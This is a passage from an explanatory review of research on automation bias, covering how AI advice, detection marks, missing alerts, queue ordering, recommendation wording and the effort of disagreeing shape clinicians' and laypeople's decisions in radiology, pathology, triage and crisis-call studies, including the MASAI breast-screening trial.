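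A wrong recommendation can sway people even if they don't defer to machines more than to other people. In the trust game described earlier, players followed advice labelled as coming from an AI but not the same advice labelled as coming from a human expert. But Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. A junior nurse might therefore enter the wrong level just as readily if a colleague suggested it. However, the software may repeat the mistake with every similar patient, while the colleague would be advising on only one.

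### How far an estimate moves

Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, described earlier, also measured anchoring. The experts assessed 20 tissue images without the AI, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimate shown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others. It reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

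A statistical model of the second estimates gave the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure a weight of 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring and note that it exceeds the 0.3 or so that people typically give to advice from others. When they split the estimates by the quality of the advice, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 if it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 if it was further away. The experts therefore relied less on the AI when its advice was worse, but still gave bad advice some weight.

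These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group made both estimates without it. People who judge the same image by eye on two occasions seldom give the same number. An expert whose first estimate was much too high is likely to give a lower one two weeks later, even without advice. If the AI's figure is near the truth, this change will look like the AI's influence. The same effect exaggerates the difference between 0.74 and 0.30, since the images on which the AI was closer to the truth include many on which the first estimate was unusually bad.

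The count of harmful corrections has the same weakness. Rosbach and colleagues classed an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold used in DNA testing. An expert who estimated 27 per cent the first time and 23 per cent the second may have moved from the right side to the wrong one, and the change counts as automation bias if the AI was also on the wrong side. Some of the 38 harmful corrections, and some of the 29 helpful ones, may be chance variation of this kind. A third group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how many.

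### Urgency ratings after consulting a chatbot

*How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making* (Gomez, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on triage advice that avoided the fortnight's gap. The 49 participants were laypeople, mostly under 25, recruited through university channels and Reddit. Each participant read five scenarios in which someone described a patient's symptoms, such as those of a friend's child. They rated the urgency of each case on a slider from 0 to 100, divided into four equal bands for self-care, non-urgent care, urgent care and emergency care. They then consulted a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to act as an emergency physician. The chatbot asked up to three questions and recommended one of the four levels, and the participant then rated the case again.

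The average weight of advice was 0.62 for a chatbot with an analytical manner and 0.63 for one with an empathic manner. Both figures are higher than the 0.54 that Rosbach and colleagues cite for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. The chatbot figures are only approximate, because Gomez and colleagues converted each recommended level into the midpoint of its band and ignored the direction of movement. If a participant first chose 85, was told the case was an emergency (midpoint 87.5) and then chose 95, the formula gives a weight of 4. Gomez and colleagues removed 19 of the 245 ratings as outliers, but the remaining weights still varied widely.

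Participants chose the right level 35 per cent of the time before the conversation and 47 per cent afterwards. The analytical chatbot's advice was right 55 per cent of the time and the empathic chatbot's 50 per cent, so participants would have done slightly better on average by always following the advice. Their confidence rose from 3.58 to 3.85 on a five-point scale, although more than half of their final answers were wrong.

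The chatbots consistently failed to identify cases suitable for self-care. Participants had recognised a few of these cases unaided. Anyone who followed the chatbot on one of these cases over-triaged the patient, and a service that gave such advice to the public would send people to clinics when they could have stayed at home.

Participants who were less sure of their first rating moved further towards the advice. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered the weight of advice by 0.18. Relying more on advice when unsure is sensible if people are unsure mainly when they are wrong, but it also makes unsure people more likely to follow bad advice. The rise in average accuracy from 35 to 47 per cent does not show how often this happened, because many right ratings could still have become wrong.

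### Time pressure and experience

Triage staff rarely have long to decide, and time pressure may make them defer more to AI. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by putting a ten-second countdown on half the images. Harmful corrections were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 decisions each. But under the countdown, experts gave the AI more weight (0.48, up from 0.41) and their own first estimate less (0.50, down from 0.57).

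Relying more on the AI under time pressure is not necessarily a mistake. Without its help, the experts were less accurate when hurried, with an average error of 15.3 points compared with 13.6. By the formula above, a person whose own estimates get worse should give more weight to advice that has not changed. With the AI's help, the hurried experts' average error was 12.2 points, almost as low as without the countdown.

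Rosbach and colleagues did find that mistakes were more severe with the countdown. When experts accepted a harmful correction, their estimates were 27.8 points from the truth on average, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. But each average comes from only 19 decisions that varied greatly, so the difference could easily be chance. The earlier experiments they cite had conflicting results. In one, people depended more on automation under time pressure, and in another they depended on it less. A countdown is also unlike the pressure on a triage nurse, which comes from the number of people waiting and from interruptions.

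The evidence on experience is more consistent. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, a difference of about 0.18 between experts with under 5 years' experience and those with over 15. Average reliance was 0.51. However, only two of the 28 experts had under 5 years' experience.

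Relying less on AI advice is an advantage only if people still follow the advice when it is right. The pathology result covers good and bad advice together, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced staff may also underuse accurate advice. The mammography result is more encouraging, because the very experienced readers did as well as the others when the suggestion was right and much better when it was wrong, presumably because their own readings were better. They still gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The veteran pilots, by contrast, were more prone to omission errors.

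### Why the estimates differ so much

Published figures for the effect of wrong advice range from a few per cent to 60 points. Much of that range comes from how researchers built and scored the tests.

| Experiment | Share of recommendations wrong | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 right ones | Same readers with right suggestions | 37 to 60 points fewer correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
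| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts | About half substantially inaccurate | Own estimates two weeks earlier | Harmful corrections in 7% of all decisions |
| Trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Another group with unaltered advice | 14 points fewer correct diagnoses across all cases |
| Gomez and colleagues, 49 laypeople | 45% to 50% | Own ratings before the advice | 12 points more correct ratings across all cases |

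The size of the measured effect can vary several-fold depending on which cases and doctors are counted. In the Pakistani trial, the group with planted errors made the right first-choice diagnosis 14 percentage points less often, averaged over all six cases. If the three unaltered cases showed no difference, the gap on the other three was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected and otherwise similar, the gap among doctors who consulted it was about 41 points.

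Wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' scores by 37 to 60 points, but only 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, so the loss averaged over all 40 mammograms is 11 to 18 points. That is much closer to the pathologists' 7 per cent. Sánchez notes that the experiment's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. If the software were wrong in 3 cases out of 100 and the readers responded in the same way, the average loss would be 1 to 2 points.

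People may respond differently to a system that is rarely wrong. Romeo and Conti report that people check a system less when they believe it is highly reliable. An experiment with many errors may therefore exaggerate how often wrong advice does harm, but underestimate how readily people would follow a rare wrong recommendation from a good system. Dratsch and colleagues presumably began with ten correct suggestions for this reason. It is unclear how much this initial run matters. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of Alzheimer's diagnosis, cites a study in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

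Rosbach and colleagues quote two older reviews that each tried to summarise the effect in a single number. In a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. A meta-analysis of a small number of healthcare studies found that wrong advice made an incorrect judgement 26 per cent more likely. The second figure is relative, so clinicians who would misjudge 20 patients in 100 without advice would misjudge 25 with wrong advice. That effect is far smaller than the one the radiologists showed.

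Rosbach and colleagues' 7 per cent falls within Goddard's 6 to 11 per cent, but this is weak evidence for their suggestion that the effect is robust across medical specialties. The share of decisions that end in a harmful correction depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician was right to begin with, and how readily clinicians defer. Two studies could therefore both report 7 per cent even if clinicians deferred far more readily in one than in the other. A hospital would learn more from the share of wrong recommendations that staff accepted after first judging the case correctly, which it could combine with the error rate of its own software.

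### Experts doing their own work

Participants' motivation may matter as much as the test's design. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online job marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly, on questions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave people with medical knowledge tasks unlike their normal work, such as labelling articles by topic. In the rest, specialists did a task from their own job, and the evidence of automation bias was much weaker. The survey counts three of these studies, although that brings the total to ten rather than nine. The four studies that found no automation bias also tested specialists on realistic tasks.

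Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the reported bias could come from participants who had no reason to check the AI carefully. That is plausible, and a good reason not to apply results from online workers to a triage desk. But the two sets of studies differed in other ways. In most of the studies that found bias, participants made predictions, which are harder to make and to check than judgements about the present. Specialists are also hard to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect.

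Large effects also appear among professionals doing familiar kinds of task. The radiologists were reading mammograms, and the Pakistani doctors were diagnosing patients on paper. No patient would suffer from a mistake, so these participants lacked one motive they would have at work to avoid mistakes. Neither experiment can show how much difference that motive would have made.

The problem seems to persist with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. They were doing their own work and could read the tracing that contradicted the computer.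 The study does not show how many would have misread the tracing unaided. In the other three quarters of cases they did not accept the error, a better record than even the very experienced radiologists had with planted suggestions.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A written case usually gives the relevant facts whether or not the reader would have thought to ask for them. At a triage desk, the nurse gets much of the evidence only by asking questions or taking measurements. If a suggested level 4 leads her to ask fewer questions, she may never learn the fact that would have contradicted it. An experiment that gives participants all the facts at the start cannot detect this effect.

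## How flags, silence and queue order direct attention

When a radiologist opens an image, all the evidence in it is on the screen, but she still has to look in the right place. Eye tracking records where readers look and for how long, so researchers can measure how software changes their search before they reach a judgement. The software can mark a suspicious spot, leave an image unmarked, or change an image's place in the reading queue.

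### Where a flag sends the eye

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). When an AI system scored suspicious regions, the radiologists looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5 per cent of the breast instead of 11.1. Total reading time did not change significantly, so the extra time spent on the cancer was probably taken partly from the rest of the breast.

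Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and the radiologists did distinguish cancers from normal cases better with the AI. The share of cancers they detected rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent, though the increase was just short of statistical significance. But the search is more efficient only if the software has marked the right place. A radiologist who looks at a seventh less of the breast is less likely to notice a second cancer that the software missed, and average accuracy can rise even if some cancers are missed this way.

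A flag does not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes drawn around suspected nodules, and again at least two weeks later without the boxes. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so some of the longer search may reflect unfamiliarity with the task, but that would not make them find the nodule sooner.

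The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, and they drew none on 12 X-rays that showed a nodule. One radiologist got 8 of these 12 right in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes (8 against 7, and 7 against 5). The first radiologist was also the fastest of the three and agreed with the boxes about 95 per cent of the time. Three readers and 12 images are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they show how a group average could hide one person who has largely stopped searching.

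### Silence as an all-clear

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) was an early study measuring what happens when software leaves a cancer unmarked. It examined an older program that marked suspicious areas and left readers to interpret them. A British trial with 50 readers had found that the marks made no significant difference, on average, to how many cancers readers caught, but the trial included few cancers that the program had missed.

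Alberdi and colleagues assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the program had missed. It had marked only the wrong place in 11 of these and nothing in the other nine. Twenty readers assessed the set with the program's output. They did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to assess the same set without the output. A correct decision meant recalling a woman with cancer for further tests, or not recalling a healthy woman.

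| Type of case | Correct with the program | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers later reviewed these cancers knowing the correct answers, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from the readers' comments that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. The gap remained when those six were excluded. Readers recalled 33 per cent of the remaining unmarked cancers with the program and 54 per cent without it.

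The 25-point gap on unmarked cancers may still overstate the effect of silence, because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the program recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers the program had marked correctly, so these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers is due to that reluctance, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points.

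The readers also had some reason to feel reassured when the program marked nothing. All 20 had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included between 7 and 13 with no marks, and only one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the program would do worse. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought that the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

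Alberdi and colleagues suggest that silence could have misled the readers in two ways. They may have stopped searching too soon, or they may have noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, the first is weak automation bias and the second is closer to the strong form.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a current commercial AI system and eye-tracking cameras. Their participants were the ten British breast-screening readers mentioned earlier, whose gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with the AI. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, and on those 14 the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI.

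The change in their gaze was much smaller. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) a second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. A 6 per cent fall in the fixation rate seems unlikely to account for such a large loss on its own. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

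As in the older study, readers also recalled fewer healthy women with the software. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. One of these mammograms, which AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces, had three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six readers wrongly picked out an area for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. A low score beside a mark may reassure a reader much as the absence of a mark does.

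Readers always did the round with AI second, and no group read the set twice without it, so both changes could come partly from readers being more cautious about recalls the second time. Hall's conclusion that false marks pose comparatively little risk to a reader's judgement is true of the change the AI caused, but with a specificity of 39 per cent, the typical reader still wrongly recalled about six in ten of these healthy women.

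### Why rare targets are easier to miss

At least half the mammograms in both experiments showed cancer, whereas in routine screening fewer than one in a hundred do. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. People who have found nothing in hundreds of images have little reason to keep searching the next one and tend to want stronger evidence before they report something.

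Software makes targets rarer still among the cases it does not flag. In the dispatch example, one call in 100 was critical overall, but only about one in 640 unflagged calls was. Someone who checked 100 unflagged calls a day would see a critical one about every six working days. If she overlooked it, she might not find out for months, and in the meantime she would have grown more confident that unflagged calls were safe.

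Targets remain rare even after software removes the easy cases. In Wolfe's example, 0.4 per cent of a screening population have cancer. If software set aside half of the mammograms without missing any cancers, the prevalence in the other half would be only 0.8 per cent.

*MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical software, introduces the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of what is known about the system's misses. It predicts that this problem becomes more dangerous as clinicians come to trust a system more. But if they trust it more because its detection has improved, the absence of an alert is better evidence of safety than before. The prediction is more convincing for unusual patients, because a system can earn trust by performing well on common cases and still miss rare ones.

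Neither mammography experiment varied the proportion of cancers, so it is uncertain how much rarity adds to the effect of silence. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a series of visual-search experiments, comes closer to testing this. It reports that people relied too heavily on detection software, that a strongly worded message about the software's fallibility reduced this over-reliance, and that the result was similar when targets were rarer. A milder message had no effect.

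### When most flags are false

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after many false ones. It is partly learned. If four flags in five are false, staff come to expect, usually correctly, that the next one will be false. But true and false flags look the same, so staff also become slower to act on true ones. Checking each flag also takes time, which gives busy staff another reason to dismiss it quickly.

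The older mammography program could easily have caused this fatigue, since it placed an average of about two marks on each case, most of them false. Readers who had used it before recalled 81 per cent of the cancers it marked correctly, while readers without it recalled 90 per cent of the same cancers. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that correct marks did harm. Still, if readers had taken the marks seriously, those who saw them should have done better than those who did not. The comparison cannot show whether false alarms wore readers down or readers had a low opinion of the marks from the start. Telling these apart would require a study that followed the same readers as the false alarms accumulated.

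The time lost to false flags is easier to measure. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of software for detecting bleeding on head scans. Radiologists took 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read scans with a false flag. If the software raised 297 false flags in 10,000 scans, as in the dispatch example, the extra reading would take about six hours. The study concluded that in busy departments where bleeding is rare, such delays may outweigh the benefits.

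Radiologists in that study also spent 1 minute 5 seconds longer on scans in which the software had missed a finding. This is some evidence that silence doesn't always lead to a hasty reading, although the scans that software gets wrong may take longer to read anyway.

According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues say that readers often dismiss false marks, so vendors should reduce the number of cancers their systems miss, but without increasing the number of marks. Their readers spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Achieving both aims requires a more accurate system, because lowering the score at which a given system marks an area catches more cancers but also produces more false marks.

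### A place in the queue

Suppose ten scans are waiting for one radiologist, who takes five minutes to read each. Software ranks the scans by urgency and wrongly puts an urgent one last. That scan waits 45 minutes before she starts to read it, though nobody has judged it non-urgent. If it had arrived third and kept its place, it would have waited ten minutes. The radiologist cannot override the ranking based on what the scan shows, because she has not yet seen it.

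The urgent scan waits longer if new scans keep arriving. If a newly flagged scan arrives every ten minutes and goes ahead of it, the wait is 85 minutes. Its place at the end of the queue can also limit how long she spends on it. If her shift ends after 48 minutes and no new scans arrive, she has three minutes for it, unless she leaves it for a colleague.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated this on a larger scale with data from a university hospital in Hamburg. They recorded how quickly 1,408 X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists reported on them, then simulated about a million X-rays. In the simulation, software looked for eight kinds of finding and ranked each X-ray by the most urgent one it detected. The most urgent was pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall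 can make the lung collapse. The times below are for X-rays that show a pneumothorax, measured from taking the X-ray to finishing the report.

| Reading order | Average (minutes) | Longest (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI with a 5% false-alarm rate | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| AI with a 5% miss rate | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| AI with a 5% false-alarm rate and a limit on waiting | 38.5 | 979 |
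| Perfect software | 30.3 | 320 |

The AI more than halved the average time, but the longest time rose by almost five hours because some X-rays went to the back of the queue by mistake. Setting the software to miss fewer cases did not help, because it then raised false alarms for pneumothorax on 20 per cent of the X-rays without one, and these went ahead of any case it still missed. Moving any X-ray to the front after a set wait, whatever the software had found, removed most of the increase in the longest time and added only three minutes to the average.

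Baltruschat and colleagues do not give an average time for the cases the software missed, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At the lower false-alarm rate, the software missed 18 per cent of pneumothoraces. If those it detected took about 30 minutes, as they did with perfect software, the missed ones must have taken about an hour on average, because the overall average was 35.6 minutes. That is still less than 80 minutes, probably because many of these X-rays showed another finding that the software did flag. A pneumothorax with nothing flagged would have waited among the normal X-rays, whose average time rose from 80 to 114 minutes.

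*Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes three months at Geisinger, an American hospital group, during which software moved routine head scans to the urgent list whenever it detected bleeding. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a recent review, reports that the median time to detection fell from 512 minutes to 19, evidently in the same study. The software only promoted scans, so a scan with a missed bleed stayed on the routine list. It could wait longer while promoted scans were read, but it did not drop to the bottom, as it might have if the software had ranked all scans in a single list.

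The gain is smaller where staff already work quickly. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found that similar software shortened the delay before someone viewed inpatient and outpatient scans, but found no significant reduction for emergency scans, which hospitals presumably read promptly anyway.

### One reader or two in the MASAI trial

Software can also decide how many people look at a case. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest, about 90 per cent of the total according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance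 in breast screening*. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The other figures come from the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

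Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They are the best available check on harm from misses. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent and narrowly did so, as the upper limit of the interval is an 18 per cent increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the published analysis presents these comparisons as descriptive only.

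The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, and it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years under standard reading. Some would have become dangerous later, while others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and describes this as a sign of real benefit. If that is right, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds.

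The design limited the effect of a wrong score. A low score removed only the second reader, so a radiologist still examined every mammogram. The time saved came from the cases least likely to show cancer, and the highest-scoring tenth still had two readers. Sánchez describes a planned interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found that detection had not declined and that the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

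The MASAI trial does not show that radiologists resisted the reassurance of a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of cancers detected at screening but to only 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist who could see a score below 10. In the trial, radiologists reading alone may have missed some cancers that two unaided readers would have caught, while the marks and scores helped radiologists find more cancers elsewhere. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate these effects.

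Its results also apply most directly to one version of one system. A newer version scored 93.5 per cent of the cancers detected at screening as 10, which would send more of them to two readers, but it did no better on interval cancers. Evidence from other programmes is encouraging, though not randomised. In a German study of 463,094 women, also described in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar.

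A child-protection hotline or a security team could copy MASAI's scoring without its safeguards. If the hotline closed low-scoring reports unread, it would remove both human readers, whereas MASAI removed only the second. Unless the hotline followed up those families, it also couldn't count the children it had missed, as MASAI could count interval cancers.

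## How wording, defaults and the cost of disagreeing frame the decision

Even if a hotline's staff read every report, the way the software presents a prediction can change what they decide. Designers can have it show a number, warn of a risk, recommend an action, or fill in the decision in advance and leave staff to change it.

### A recommendation or a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared two of these forms in an online experiment with 438 clinicians, recruited through American and Canadian hospitals, and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man having a mental health emergency, then chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn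 violent. Both mistakes are dangerous, since a violent patient may hurt an ambulance crew and a police response may put a non-violent patient at risk.

The summaries described the man as white or African-American, and some also mentioned that he was Muslim. The researchers randomly varied these details across participants while keeping the emergency the same.

A baseline group had no advice. Everyone else had advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, a language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other suggested it equally often for all groups. Some participants saw the output as a prescriptive recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a descriptive flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of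 violence".

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no difference. If participants called the police for 40 per cent of white men, for example, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 51 per cent of African-American men. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No advice | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
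|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American or white | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Clinicians: model suggested police or did not | – | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
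| Non-experts: model suggested police or did not | – | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups did when they were given biased recommendations, and the clinicians' experience did little to prevent this. When they were given biased flags instead, there was no significant difference.

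The bottom two rows suggest why. Participants followed the biased model's recommendations closely, but its flags had no detectable effect on them. Their decisions stayed even-handed because they decided much as they would have without the flags. Adam and colleagues attribute this to flags leaving people room to use their own judgement. A participant who sees a warning of violence still has to decide whether the summary describes a man who might turn violent, whereas one who sees a recommendation to call the police can follow it without making that judgement.

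However, a correct flag doesn't help if people ignore it. The non-experts did not respond significantly to the unbiased model's flags either. The clinicians did, but much less than to its recommendations. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased model's flags because it called for the police unreasonably often. That can be only part of the explanation, because clinicians followed the same model when it made recommendations.

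The recommendations and flags differed in more than wording. When the model did not suggest the police, participants in the recommendation groups saw advice to send medical help, while those in the flag groups saw nothing. The recommendations could therefore push participants toward or away from calling the police, while the flags could only push them toward it. Showing a message such as "no sign of violence" on the unflagged calls would have made the comparison fairer.

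The evidence that flags weakened the model's influence is stronger than the evidence that they removed the racial disparity. The clinicians' ratio for following the biased model was 2.82 with recommendations and 0.87 with flags, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Their ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for flags runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes 1.54.

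Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries stated race and religion openly. In one, a man had taken no drugs or alcohol "as he is a practicing Muslim". Participants may have noticed these details and guarded against a prejudice that a name or an accent might have triggered without their noticing, so the finding that they were unbiased without advice is uncertain. The experiment also measured only whether participants treated the groups equally, not whether they sent the right kind of help.

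### When disagreeing takes extra work

Participants in the crisis-call experiment could reject the model's advice without extra effort or penalty. At work, disagreeing may require extra clicks, a written reason or a supervisor's approval. These requirements can change a person's decision without changing their view of the case.

The dispatch example shows how. There, escalation was justified when the probability that a call was critical exceeded 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. Suppose that going against the software also costs the dispatcher some effort, k, measured on a scale where a false escalation costs 1. There are now two thresholds:

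escalate an unflagged call if the probability exceeds (1 + k) ÷ 51

dismiss a flagged call if the probability is below (1 − k) ÷ 51

Between these two probabilities, she does whatever the software suggests. If k is 0.6, the range runs from 0.8 to 3.1 per cent. The unflagged call with laboured breathing had a 3 per cent chance of being critical, which is inside the range, so she no longer escalates it. Her patients would probably not consider a few minutes of paperwork more than half as bad as a false escalation, but she is the one who has to do it.

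Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of making disagreement take more work on 2,784 American crowdworkers. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half of the participants could reject a figure by marking it incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

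Participants who had to enter the right figure made significantly fewer corrections. They missed more errors, but they also made fewer needless changes to correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the other half, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work made participants more inclined to accept the AI's figures. Looking for the right figure may also have shown some of them that the AI's figure was right.

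Whether that exchange is harmful depends on which mistakes matter more. Beck and colleagues gave missed errors and needless changes equal weight. If a nurse has to justify changing a suggested level 4 to a 2, she may make fewer needless changes but leave more emergencies at level 4. One such miss could do more harm than many needless changes.

Accepting an AI recommendation is often the quickest option, even if nobody designed it that way. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes professional annotators who checked boxes that an AI had drawn around faces. Accepting a box took the least time, rejecting one took longer, and drawing one themselves took longest.

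Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this had no meaningful effect on performance. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so a larger reward might have worked. Participants may also have been doing their best already. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31 per cent of errors that they could not recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions.

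Half of the participants saw three correct figures first and the others saw three wrong ones, but this did not affect later decisions either. This suggests that the ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment may have mattered less than one might expect, although three figures are a much shorter run.

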